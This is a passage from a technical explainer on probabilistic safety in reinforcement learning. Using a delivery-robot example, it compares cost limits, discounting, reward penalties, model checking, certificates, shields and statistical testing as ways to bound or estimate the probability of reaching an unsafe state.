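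Which measure is better depends on the harm. If a motor overheats a little on each step above a certain speed, the number of such steps matters, and p would treat one step and a thousand alike. For a fall or a collision, the first violation usually does most of the harm. (Neither measure looks specifically at the worst runs, as conditional value at risk does.)

Some algorithms use both the probability of a future violation and the expected cumulative cost. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) estimates the two separately. In states where the safest policy can avoid a violation, the method maximises reward under a zero-cost constraint. Where a violation is unavoidable, it minimises the cumulative cost, so that the policy does as little damage as possible and returns to safety if it can. When outcomes are random, the method uses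 the estimated probability to weight these two aims.

### What the usual cost limit permits

*Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard approach to safe exploration. It also introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. Safety Gymnasium is a later collection of similar tasks.

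The usual limit in these benchmarks is an average cost of 25 per run. *OmniSafe* (2023), which describes a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, calls this the target cost for a safe policy. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this limit in all its Safety Gymnasium tasks.

*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) describes a typical navigation task in which the robot incurs a cost of 1 on each step that it overlaps a hazard. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) caps its Safety Gym runs at 1,000 steps. In a run of that length, the robot can spend an average of 2.5% of its steps inside a hazard and still meet a cost limit of 25.

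Limiting the average to 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step run barely constrains p, the probability of reaching an unsafe state. A policy that averages exactly 25 could spend 25 steps in a hazard on every run, which gives p = 1, or all 1,000 steps there in one run out of 40, which gives p = 2.5%. The union bound gives only p ≤ 25, which is true of any probability. In general, a limit of 1 or more on the expected number of unsafe steps allows a violation in every run.

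In *OmniSafe*, some policies probably met the safety target even though every run reached an unsafe state. Some of its algorithms end a run once the violations exceed the permitted amount, and according to a footnote, this is why their average costs are exactly 25.00. If no run's cost can exceed 25, an average of exactly 25 means that every run reached that limit, so p would be 1.

Two policies with the same p can also fall on opposite sides of the limit. In one navigation task in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, an algorithm with an average cost of 23.3 meets the limit and one with 30.3 exceeds it. Either could enter a hazard in every run or in only a small share of them.

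The limit varies. *SCPO* (2023), which introduces another safe reinforcement learning algorithm, uses 25 for two tasks with runs of only 250 steps, which permits a violation on a tenth of the steps. For a third task of the same length, the limit is 0.2. If each violation there counts for at least 1, the union bound usefully limits p to at most 20%.

Researchers who want to avoid all violations can set the limit to 0. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that this worked better than the other limits they tried for the constrained algorithms in their comparison. *SB-TRPO* (2025) also uses a limit of 0 and reports a safety probability for each task alongside the cost. Its results table marks the methods whose safety probability is below 50%, so a limit of 0 does not ensure that the trained policy avoids violations. Some tasks may also be too hard for such a limit. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement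 Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* notes that the original version of its navigation task was not designed for zero cost, and instead uses a setting with eight hazards of radius 0.3 metres.

### Discounting treats a run as if it might end early

Discounting multiplies a cost at step t by γ<sup>t</sup>. To see what this does to a safety measure, imagine that after each step a power cut ends the run with probability 1 − γ. The run is still going at step t with probability γ<sup>t</sup>, so the discounted cost of a full run equals the average undiscounted cost of a run with power cuts. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, describe this equivalence. (Their formula has an extra factor of 1 − γ, which looks like a slip, but it does not affect comparisons between policies.)

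With γ = 0.9, an endless run lasts ten steps on average before the power cut. The discounted cost therefore says little about what happens after a few dozen steps, and it can rank policies in the wrong order. Compare three policies whose runs end when they fail:

| Policy | p | Discounted cost at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of failure at step 1 | 0.02 | 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 |
| 10% chance of failure at step 20 | 0.10 | 0.9<sup>20</sup> × 0.10 = 0.012 |
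| Certain failure at step 50 | 1 | 0.9<sup>50</sup> = 0.005 |

A limit of 0.015 on the discounted cost would reject the policy that fails in 2% of runs and accept the other two, including the policy that always fails, which has the lowest discounted cost of the three.

The discounted cost is not an upper bound on p either. The proof above relied on every run with a violation adding at least 1 to the sum, but with discounting, a violation at step 20 adds only 0.12. Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022) write in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* that a limit on the discounted cost bounds a "discounted probability" of violating the constraints, and that the policy may still violate them in use.

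Over a limited horizon, the designer can correct for this. Each violation in the first T steps adds at least γ<sup>T</sup> to the discounted cost, so p<sub>T</sub> is at most the discounted cost divided by γ<sup>T</sup>. Paternain and colleagues use this bound to guarantee, for tasks without a fixed end, that p<sub>T</sub> is at most δ if the expected discounted number of unsafe steps is at most δγ<sup>T</sup>. For δ = 0.1, T = 20 and γ = 0.9, the discounted limit is 0.012. The policy that fails at step 20 just meets this limit, and its p is exactly 10%. The policy that fails at step 50 also meets it, which is consistent with the guarantee because the guarantee covers only the first 20 steps.

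The correction becomes useless for long runs. With γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, dividing by γ<sup>T</sup> multiplies the discounted cost by about 23,000. Even with the milder safety discount of 0.995 in *SCPO*, a violation at the end of a 250-step run has a weight of only about 0.29.

Discounting has an advantage when the horizon is unlimited, because p is then 1 for every policy with a constant risk per step. The discounted number of unsafe steps is never more than 1/(1 − γ), and it can still distinguish a policy that enters U often from one that rarely does. It is reasonable to minimise in training, but it is a poor substitute for p for judging whether a policy is safe enough.

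### A limit on each step is weaker than a limit on the run

"The policy is safe at every step with probability 99%" means that P(s<sub>t</sub> ∈ U) is at most 1% for each t. It doesn't limit p to 1%, though it may sound as if it does. Paternain and colleagues distinguish this per-step condition from their definition, which requires the entire trajectory to stay in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ.

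Suppose a run has 100 steps and the probability of being in U is exactly 1% at each of them. The reach probability can then be anything from 1% to 100%:

- If a faulty sensor keeps the robot in U throughout one run in a hundred, and other runs are safe, p is 1%.
- If the steps are independent, p is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%.
- If every run has exactly one unsafe step, equally likely to be any of the 100, p is 100%.

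We cannot tell from the single-step probabilities whether the same runs are unsafe at each step. But if a robot that enters U can never leave, like the delivery robot at the bottom of the stairs, then every run that has entered U by step T is still in U at step T, so P(s<sub>T</sub> ∈ U) = p<sub>T</sub>.

A designer can guarantee that p is at most δ for the whole run by dividing δ into limits for the individual steps. For a 1% limit over 100 steps, each step gets 0.01%, and the union bound ensures that p is at most 1%. If violations at different steps are independent, these limits are only slightly stricter than necessary, since a policy that reaches the limit at every step has a p of 0.995%. If all the violations happen in the same runs, p is only 0.01%, so the limits are a hundred times stricter than necessary. The limits can also be unequal, so a designer might give most of the 1% to the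 few steps in which a robot crosses a busy corridor.

If each step has zero probability of being unsafe, the sum of these probabilities over all steps is also zero, and so is p. Requiring each step to be safe almost surely is therefore as strong as requiring the whole run to be safe almost surely.

### A penalty in the reward leaves p unknown

A designer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the policy enters U, instead of setting a limit. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the policy, but the resulting p depends on the size of the penalty relative to the other rewards.

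Suppose the delivery robot loses 1 point per step and an extra w points if it falls, with no bonus for a delivery. The long route takes 2.868 more steps on average and reduces the probability of a fall by 0.01463, so it scores better only if w is greater than 2.868/0.01463, which is about 196. The best policy therefore has a p of 1.96% for any w below 196 and 0.50% for any w above it. If the designer doubles the penalty per step, the threshold rises to 392, although the stairs are no more dangerous.

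A designer with a limit of 1% would have to know all this to choose w. Even a large increase in w, from 10 to 190, does not change p. Raising w from 200 to a million doesn't change it either, because 0.50% is the lowest p available. At w = 196, the routes have the same expected return, so the penalty alone does not determine p.

Paternain and colleagues find no straightforward relation between the weights in a reward and the resulting probabilities of safety. They add that a large safety weight can produce a policy that is safe because it doesn't carry out its task. According to Chen and colleagues, a fixed weight isn't guaranteed to give the same solution as the constraint, except in special cases such as convex problems.

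OpenAI, quoted in VentureBeat (2019), illustrated the problem with a "collision fine". If the reward for each trip is large enough, the policy that maximizes total reward may complete the trips despite many collisions. The alternative, as in Geibel's algorithm, is to choose an acceptable collision rate and let the algorithm adjust the fine until the policy meets that rate. Such a method controls p only if it compares p itself with the limit, and not an average count of collisions.

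Nangue Tasse and colleagues defend the use of rewards alone, and ask how large the penalty must be for every optimal policy to be as safe as possible. They define a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state from every starting state. They then prove that a reward at unsafe states below the following value, the "Minmax penalty", is sufficient:

$$\bar{R} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}.$$

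R<sub>min</sub> and R<sub>max</sub> are the smallest and largest ordinary rewards. D, the diameter, is the longest average time any policy can take to reach an end state from any starting state. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For any two different policies, there is a starting state where their probabilities of a safe ending differ most, and C is the smallest such difference across all pairs of policies. The penalty needs to be larger when the task is long, because the policy has more ordinary reward to gain or lose, and when C is small, because giving up that reward adds little safety.

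For the delivery robot, the ordinary rewards lie between −1 and 0, D is 5.52 and C is 0.0146, so the formula gives a penalty of about 377. This is sufficient, as the theorem guarantees, but it is nearly twice the penalty of 196 that the robot needs. The other half of the theorem is that an optimal policy is unsafe whenever the penalty is smaller than the formula's value. That claim is too strong, because a penalty of 250 already makes the long route optimal here.

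The result is also limited to undiscounted rewards, unsafe states that end the run, and C greater than zero. If two different policies are equally safe from every state, C is 0 and the formula gives no finite penalty. Most importantly, the theorem concerns the smallest p that any policy can achieve, not a chosen limit δ. If the safest possible policy falls in 30% of runs, the theorem guarantees a policy that falls that often. If δ is 1% and a policy with p = 0.9% would earn far more than one with p = 0.1%, the Minmax penalty still leads to the safer policy.

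The algorithm in *ROSARL* cannot calculate C and D, because that would require information about every possible policy. Instead, it sets C to 1 and estimates the penalty from the highest and lowest values it has predicted so far. The theorem does not cover this estimate. In the paper's experiment in a small grid world with lava, using large penalties to be cautious made the policy take longer to learn.

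### Turning the limit on p into a cost

An algorithm could constrain p directly, but it would learn only one thing from each run, whether the policy entered U. If it did so in a run of a thousand actions, the algorithm would have trouble working out which action caused the failure. A cost at each step gives more detailed feedback.

Paternain and colleagues therefore replace the limit on p with a stricter limit on the count. They require the average proportion of safe steps to be at least 1 − δ/(T + 1). The expected number of unsafe steps over T + 1 steps is then at most δ, so p<sub>T</sub> ≤ δ by the union bound. The delivery robot failed this same counting constraint on both routes, so the constraint can rule out policies that meet the original limit on p.

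How much reward this costs is the subject of a theorem by Chen and colleagues. Let V<sub>p</sub> be the best expected return under the limit on p, and V<sub>c</sub> the best under the limit on the count. If the program can represent every possible policy, then

$$V_c \le V_p \le V_c + \lambda\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1}.$$

The multiplier λ measures how much return the policy could gain per unit of relaxation in the counting constraint. The loss is small if δ is small and safety is easy to achieve, but a small δ alone doesn't guarantee this, because λ depends on δ and can be large when safety is hard to achieve. Chen and colleagues also derived a formula for improving p directly by gradient steps, and report that it gave a better balance of return and safety in a navigation task.

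In direct training, the gradient estimates vary a lot from one batch of runs to the next, especially when runs are long. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compromise by rewarding windows of consecutive safe steps. A window of one step gives the ordinary count, and a window as long as the run gives p. They prove that if the expected number of windows containing a violation is at most δ, then p<sub>T</sub> is too. However, a single unsafe step in the middle of a run falls within several overlapping windows, so this condition can be stricter for an intermediate window length than for either extreme. Their algorithm partly avoids this problem by adjusting the weight on safety according to whether whole runs were safe. They report better trade-offs than with either extreme on simulated driving and rolling robots, if the user chooses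 the window length well.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build the limit δ into the cost. An unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(T + 1), a safe step costs −δ/(T + 1), and the expected total must be at most 0. Over T + 1 steps, the costs sum to N − δ, where N is the number of unsafe steps, so the requirement is E[N] ≤ δ. Without discounting, meeting this requirement guarantees the joint chance constraint, a result that Mestres and colleagues credit to earlier work by Paternain and colleagues. The requirement is sufficient but not necessary, since p can be below δ when E[N] is above it.

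The new part is a bound on the error when γ is below 1. The guarantee becomes

$$p_T \le \delta + \varepsilon(\gamma), \qquad \varepsilon(\gamma) \le \frac{\delta\, T\,(1-\gamma)}{2\gamma^T}.$$

For a fixed horizon, the error shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, but it can be large in practice. For a run of 500 steps with δ = 1%, the paper's exact formula for ε guarantees p ≤ 1.3% at γ = 0.999 but only p ≤ 30% at γ = 0.99. A designer who needs the original limit can make the requirement stricter by replacing δ/(T + 1) in the costs with the smaller amount δγ<sup>T</sup>(1 − γ)/(1 − γ<sup>T+1</sup>).

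The researchers tested the approach on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone, training the policies in simulation and transferring them to the machines without further training. The humanoid learned to walk, crawl and squat within limits on its body height, among other conditions, and the drone had to avoid obstacles. In simulation, the researchers measured the share of runs with at least one violation, which estimates p. On the walking task, their method had substantially fewer violations than ordinary PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard training algorithm) and reached a comparable final reward. On the squatting task, PPO with a penalty was about as safe and performed about as well if the penalty had the right weight. That weight was "very task-dependent", and the researchers knew of no clear way to choose it in advance. On the drone task, increasing the penalties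 made PPO's training unstable.

These experiments don't test the guarantee. Training on the yes-or-no outcome of whole runs tended to stall, so the authors used a smoothed version of the step-by-step cost, which also discourages the robot from approaching the edge of the safe set. They found that discounting improved the results. The number of simulated runs per update and the size of the learning steps did not meet the assumptions of their theory, and they had no tight bounds on the errors in the estimates used in training. They describe the theoretical guarantees as loose compared with the safety the robots achieved.

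## Proving an upper limit on the probability

The delivery robot has only four states, so a couple of equations give its reach probability. A trained policy may be a neural network that acts in millions of states, or in a continuous space with infinitely many. If the designer has a model with known transition probabilities, they can still prove that p is at most δ. The proof covers every run that the model allows, including runs too rare to turn up in testing, but it applies to the real machine only if the model is accurate enough.

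### Checking every state the policy can reach

To check a trained policy with a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM or Storm, a program first builds the policy's Markov chain from the model. It starts from the initial state, looks up the policy's action probabilities, adds every state that could come next, and repeats until no new states appear. The chain omits states the policy can never reach, so it can be much smaller than the full model. The model checker then solves the chain's equations and returns p, apart from a small numerical error. The same method works for a neural network policy, because the program uses only the network's output in each state.

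*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) applies this kind of check to policies learned from demonstrations. In apprenticeship learning, the program infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour and then looks for a policy that performs about as well as the expert. Zhou and Li's agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid from one corner to the opposite one, with a 20% chance of moving at random at each step.

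All 10,000 demonstrations reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell. The expert's policy has a 24.6% probability of entering one within 64 steps, so the demonstrations cannot have been a random sample of its runs. The inferred reward function gave the goal a high reward but gave the unsafe cells about the same reward as their neighbours. The resulting policy had an 82.6% probability of entering an unsafe cell.

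| Policy | Limit in training | Probability of an unsafe state within 64 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | None | 24.6% |
| Ordinary apprenticeship learning | None | 82.6% |
| Zhou and Li's method | 20% | 19.0% |
| Zhou and Li's method | 5% | 4.2% |

The 19.0% therefore belongs to a policy from Zhou and Li's own method, and not to the expert or to ordinary apprenticeship learning.

Their method runs the model checker during training. When a policy breaks the limit, the checker returns a counterexample, a set of unsafe trajectories whose probabilities add up to more than δ. Suppose the limit for the delivery robot is 1.5%. On the short route, the robot goes straight to the edge and falls with probability 1%, falls after one extra step in the corridor with probability 0.4%, and falls after two extra steps with probability 0.16%. These probabilities add up to 1.56%, which is enough to show that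 the policy breaks the limit. Zhou and Li's program uses such trajectories as the negative examples that the demonstrations lacked. It searches for a policy close to the expert's behaviour and far from the counterexamples, and keeps only policies that pass the check.

Exact checking fails when there are too many states. Twenty on-off sensors have about a million possible combinations, and a state that includes a position or a speed has infinitely many possible values.

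### Grouping continuous states

Bacci and Parker handle continuous states by dividing the state space into regions, a technique called abstraction. Their program takes as input the equations of the environment, the trained network, the possible starting states and a horizon T. In their model, taking a given action in a given state always has the same result, so all the randomness comes from the policy.

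For each region, the program calculates a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the policy takes each action. It finds these limits by optimising over the network's equations, so they hold at every point in the region, not just at sampled points. For each action, it also finds a region that contains every state the action could lead to. A region counts as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state.

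The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities. The program finds the highest p<sub>T</sub> that any choice within these ranges can produce. Bacci and Parker prove that the policy's true p<sub>T</sub> is no higher than this value.

The bound can be too high. Suppose the delivery robot takes the short route with probability 0.3 at one end of the corridor and 0.6 at the other. If the program treats the corridor as one region, it has to use the worse value, 0.6, at every step, which gives a bound on p of 1.66%. But if the robot spends nearly all its time at the end where the probability is 0.3, the true p is about 1.26%.

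Smaller regions give narrower ranges, so the program keeps splitting each region until every range is narrower than a chosen width. To save time, it can also merge a new region into an earlier one that contains it. Bacci and Parker tested the method on three small neural policies, one each for keeping a ball bouncing, following another car without hitting it, and keeping a pendulum upright. The table shows some of their results.

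| Task | Steps | Shape of regions | Maximum width | Merging | Bound on p<sub>T</sub> | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | No | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball | 20 | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | 33 |
| Car | 7 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Car | 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.057 | 71 |

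The bounds within each task differ because of the abstraction, not the policy. For the ball, using rectangles with merging gives a bound of 63%, while using octagons proves that the policy never fails within 20 steps. A high bound is therefore not evidence that a policy is dangerous. For the car, the results show only that the true probability of failure over seven steps is between 0 and 3.1%.

The horizons are short because Bacci and Parker typically could not check longer ones within three hours. Most of that time was spent building the abstraction rather than solving it. For the pendulum, runs with finer settings did not finish in time.

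### Certificates

A certificate proves a limit on p without solving any equations. It is a function h on states with three properties:

- h(s) is never negative.
- h(s) is at least 1 for every state in U.
- Outside U, h does not rise on average in one step, so $\sum_{s'} P_\pi(s' \mid s)\, h(s') \le h(s)$.

If h has these properties, p(s) is at most h(s) for every starting state s. To prove this, stop each run when it first enters U, which does not change p. By the third property, the average value of h at step T is at most its starting value, h(s<sub>0</sub>). By step T, a fraction p<sub>T</sub> of runs have stopped in U, where h is at least 1, and h is not negative in the others. The average of h is therefore at least p<sub>T</sub>. So

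$$p_T(s_0) \le E[h(s_T)] \le h(s_0).$$

This is true for every T, so it is also true of p over an unlimited horizon. (In probability theory, a quantity that does not rise on average is a supermartingale.)

For the delivery robot on the short route, try the values 0.02 for C, 0.12 for E, 0 for D and 1 for F.

| State | h | Average of h after one step |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.02 |
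| E | 0.12 | 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.118 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

No average is higher than the value of h in the same row, so p is at most 2% starting from the corridor and 12% starting from the edge. The exact values of p are 1.96% and 11.8%.

A certificate is easy to check, even if it was hard to find, because each inequality involves only one state and its possible next states. The engineer therefore doesn't need to trust the program that produced h. But a valid certificate can be useless. For example, setting h to 1 everywhere satisfies all three conditions but proves only that p is at most 1. If a search finds no certificate with a bound below δ, the policy may still be safe enough.

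Huh and Yang use certificates to improve a policy repeatedly while keeping p within the limit. Their certificate function adds an allowance to the current policy's reach probability for each step the run is expected to last. They choose the allowance so that the total at the start is at most δ. For the short route with a limit of 5%, p is 1.96% and a run lasts 2.16 steps on average, so the allowance is about 1.4 percentage points per step. The next policy can use this allowance to take more risk, and the certificate still guarantees that its reach probability is at most 5%.

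Without approximation errors, every policy in the sequence meets the limit, and the set of safe starting states never shrinks. But Huh and Yang's program estimates the probabilities and run lengths from samples. The neural network version also replaces the certificate condition with a penalty, which does not strictly enforce it.

With continuous states, the third condition must hold at every point, and checking sampled points doesn't prove that it holds between them. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, settle for statistical bounds, which do not require a model. They use sampled runs to build two "barrier certificates", functions that give a strict and a looser estimate of the safe region. They then continue training the policy from starting states that are likely to lead to the area between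 the two estimates.

With 1,000 sampled runs, Prashant and Easwaran's bounds on the probability of a violation for Ant, a simulated walking robot, were 11% and 41% before the extra training and 9% and 18% after it. For CartPole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, the bounds fell from 21% and 48% to 10% and 15%. Prashant and Easwaran assume that runs in use will follow the same distribution as runs in training, so their bounds are closer to estimates from test runs than to a proof from a model.

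### Restricting the actions

A shield restricts the actions available to the agent so that the limit applies during training as well as afterwards. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives each state a risk budget, q. The run starts with a budget of δ. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses a budget for each state that could come next, subject to two conditions:

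$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, q(s') \le q(s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad q(s') \ge \beta(s').$$

Here β(s′) is an upper bound on the smallest reach probability that any policy could achieve from s′. The first condition stops the budget from rising on average. The second makes the budget 1 in every unsafe state, because β is 1 there. The budget therefore has all the properties of a certificate, so p is at most its starting value, δ.

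Suppose the delivery robot has a limit of 1.5%. The safest policy is the long route, so β is 0.0050 in the corridor and 0.1045 at the edge. One step on the short route requires an average budget of at least 0.4 × 0.0050 + 0.1 × 0.1045, or 1.24%. This is below the limit, so the robot may take that step. If it is still in the corridor afterwards, it can have at most 1.14% left. That is too little to take the short route again with certainty, but it can still choose between the two routes at random.

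The researchers tested the shield on six tasks, with limits from 0.1% to 5%. The shielded policy stayed within its limit throughout training and earned more reward than two standard constrained algorithms, although it learned more slowly than an unrestricted policy. The largest task was a version of Pacman whose safety model had over 100,000 states, even without the coins. The researchers could leave the coins out because the method needs only the part of the model that affects safety. That part must be known in advance, and the budgets make choosing actions more complicated.

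*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a simpler rule with two policies, a task policy for earning reward and a backup policy for staying as safe as possible. Before each action, the program calculates the probability of ever reaching U if the agent takes the task policy's action and then follows the backup policy. If this probability is below the step's budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action. The budgets for all the steps add up to at most δ.

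Equal budgets can be much too strict. Suppose the delivery robot's backup policy is to take the long route, and δ is 5% over ten steps, so each step gets 0.5%. One step on the short route followed by the backup policy has a risk of 1.24%, so the program never allows it. Yet a robot that always takes the short route falls in only 1.96% of runs, which is below the 5% limit. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that equal budgets are usually too cautious, and suggest subtracting only the immediate risk of each step from the budget and carrying the rest forward.

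Their main theorem is that p stays within δ if the budgets add up to at most δ and the backup policy's own reach probability starts below δ. This is slightly too strong as stated. Suppose δ is 1%, split equally between two steps. If every action in the first step has a 0.9% risk, the backup policy must act and take that risk. If the task policy then proposes an action with a 0.4% risk, the action is allowed because it is within the 0.5% budget, and p is about 1.3%. The certificate argument gives a correct limit, which is the backup policy's reach probability at the start plus the sum of the budgets. This limit holds because the backup policy's reach probability does not change on average when the backup policy acts, and when the task policy acts, it rises by at most the budget for that step.

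Goodall and Belardinelli compared their rule with the earlier shield on four tasks with known transition probabilities. Each safety figure in the table is the measured fraction of runs that were safe. Returns can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: safety | RECREG: return | Earlier shield: safety | Earlier shield: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1% | −21.4 | 99.0% | −26.0 |
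| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100% | 1.00 | 97.8% | 0.93 |
| Colour bomb | 99% | 99.7% | 26.3 | 98.5% | 19.0 |
| Pacman | 99% | 99.7% | 0.995 | 99.3% | 0.966 |

RECREG earned more reward on every task. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety on one task, which Goodall and Belardinelli attribute to measurement error. Their version for neural networks plans with a learned model. It had few violations in the video game Seaquest, but its guarantee depends on that model's accuracy.

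### Carrying a bound over to another policy

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, start from a policy with a known limit on p and ask how far another policy can depart from it. Each trajectory's probability is a product, and a change of policy affects only the action probabilities in it. If the new policy never takes an action with more than α times the base policy's probability, no trajectory of T steps becomes more than α<sup>T</sup> times as likely. Adding up the unsafe trajectories gives

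$$p_T(\text{new}) \le \alpha^T\, p_T(\text{base}).$$

The transition probabilities cancel out, so the method needs no model. It assumes that the environment stays the same and requires a limit for the base policy, which Cloete and colleagues obtain from test runs.

The factor α<sup>T</sup> grows quickly with the number of steps, T. If the delivery robot's base policy tosses a fair coin to choose a route, always taking the short route doubles the probability of that action, so α is 2. Over ten steps, the factor is 1,024 and the bound is well above 1, although the short route's true p is 1.95%. A base policy that always takes the long route can't provide a bound, because it gives the short route a probability of zero and no finite α is large enough.

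Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding a hazard. They used about 10,000 runs to establish an upper limit of 0.9% for the base policy. They kept T down to 21 by having the robot make decisions a tenth as often as usual. At each step, their program replaced the new policy's action probabilities with the closest ones allowed by α.

The guaranteed limit was 10% at α = 1.12 and reached 100% at about α = 1.25. Upper limits calculated afterwards from 1,000 test runs stayed at about 2.5% over this range. They were also about 2.5% at α = 1, where the new policy is the same as the base policy, so they don't show an increase in risk. At α = 1.12, successful runs were only 2.1% shorter. A policy trained with the restriction in place still had a test limit of 2.5% at α = 100, and its successful runs were 14.3% shorter, but the guaranteed limit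 was 100% by then and so ruled nothing out.

### When the model is wrong

All the proofs for the delivery robot assume that it slips at the edge with probability 0.1. If the true probability is x, the short route has

$$p = \frac{x}{5 + x}.$$

Doubling x from 0.1 to 0.2 raises p from 1.96% to 3.85%. The certificate no longer works, because the average of h after a step from the edge becomes 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.216, which is more than 0.12. With a limit of 1.5%, the shield would also wrongly let the robot take the short route for one step and then the long route, although the true probability of a fall is 2.5%. In both cases the calculation is correct for the model, so checking it again would not reveal the problem.

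Errors can compound. If the probability of moving from the corridor to the edge is also twice what the designer thought, with the increase taken from the probability of reaching the depot, p rises to 9.1%.

One remedy is to give the model a range for each uncertain probability. Bacci and Parker's ranges come from grouping states, but the same worst-case calculation works when the ranges represent uncertainty about the environment. If the designer knows only that x is between 0.05 and 0.2, p is between 0.99% and 3.85%, and the designer should compare the higher figure with δ. A certificate can also cover the whole range. With values of 0.04 for the corridor and 0.24 for the edge, its conditions hold for every x up to about 0.208, so p is at most 4% throughout the range. Covering the range raises the limit, and the limit can still fail if the range is wrong. If x is really 0.3, p is 5.7%.

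One version of RECREG learns the transition probabilities from data. Its guarantee requires the error in the learned probabilities to be at most ε′/H for every state and action, where H is the number of steps the program looks ahead and ε′ is the total error allowed. By the union bound, the calculated reach probability over H steps is then wrong by at most ε′.

Meeting this condition can take an enormous amount of data. The number of visits that Goodall and Belardinelli require to each state and action grows with (H/ε′)² and with the number of states. With H = 10 and ε′ = 0.1%, (H/ε′)² alone is 100 million.

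The condition is so demanding partly because it treats errors in all states alike. An error of 0.1 in the slip probability could change p over ten steps by as much as 1. But the robot visits the edge only about 0.196 times per delivery, so the error can change p by at most 0.1 × 0.196, or 1.96 percentage points, and the actual change is 1.89 points. A designer with limited time should therefore take the most care measuring the probabilities in dangerous states that the policy visits often.

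Cloete and colleagues' theorem also covers changes in the environment. When the slip probability doubles, the fall is the only transition that becomes more likely, and its probability doubles too. The theorem applies this factor of 2 at every step, so over ten steps the bound grows to 1,024 times the original limit. But a fall can happen only once in a run, so the true probability can at most double.

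None of these corrections helps if the model leaves out a transition. Suppose people in the corridor sometimes knock the robot straight down the stairs, with probability 0.01 per step on the short route, and the probability of reaching the depot is lower by the same amount. This raises p to 3.9%, which is slightly higher than its value when the slip probability is doubled. In Bacci and Parker's interval models, a transition has either a range of positive probabilities or a probability of exactly zero. If the designer sets this transition's probability to zero, the worst-case calculation does not include it.

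## Estimating the probability from test runs

A designer who has no model of the environment, or doesn't trust the one they have, can run the policy many times and count the runs that enter U. If k of n runs enter it, the failure rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{k}{n}.$$

If the runs are independent and start as they would in real use, the failure rate equals p on average. Researchers in formal verification call this statistical model checking. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) notes that this method avoids the explosion in the number of states that makes exact checking infeasible. The tester only has to start runs and recognise an unsafe state. Test runs must stop at some point, though, so a run still going after T steps counts as safe, and the failure rate estimates p<sub>T</sub> rather than p.

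### How precise a failure rate is

The failure rate varies from one test to the next. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The tester doesn't know p, so they use the observed failure rate instead when calculating the standard error. If the delivery robot falls in 2 of 100 test deliveries, the failure rate is 2% and the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. A common approximate 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the failure rate. Here that interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, but a probability cannot be negative.

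An exact binomial interval avoids the problem by using the probabilities of the counts themselves. The probability of exactly k failures in n independent runs is

$$\binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The upper end of the 95% interval is the value of p at which the probability of k or fewer failures is 2.5%. The lower end is the value at which the probability of k or more failures is 2.5%. The table shows the intervals for three tests with the same failure rate of 2%.

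| Runs | Falls | Standard error (percentage points) | Exact 95% interval for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.24% to 7.0% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.44 | 1.2% to 3.1% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.14 | 1.7% to 2.3% |

The 95% refers to the method. If testers repeated the whole test many times, at least 95% of their intervals would contain p.

The interval from 100 runs contains the true probabilities for both the short route (1.96%) and the long route (0.50%), so 100 runs are not enough to tell which route the robot was taking. With 1,000 runs, the interval excludes the long route's probability.

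### When no run fails

If no run fails, the formula for the standard error gives 0, as if p were certainly 0. The binomial probabilities give a more sensible answer. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which n runs without a failure would have a probability of 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

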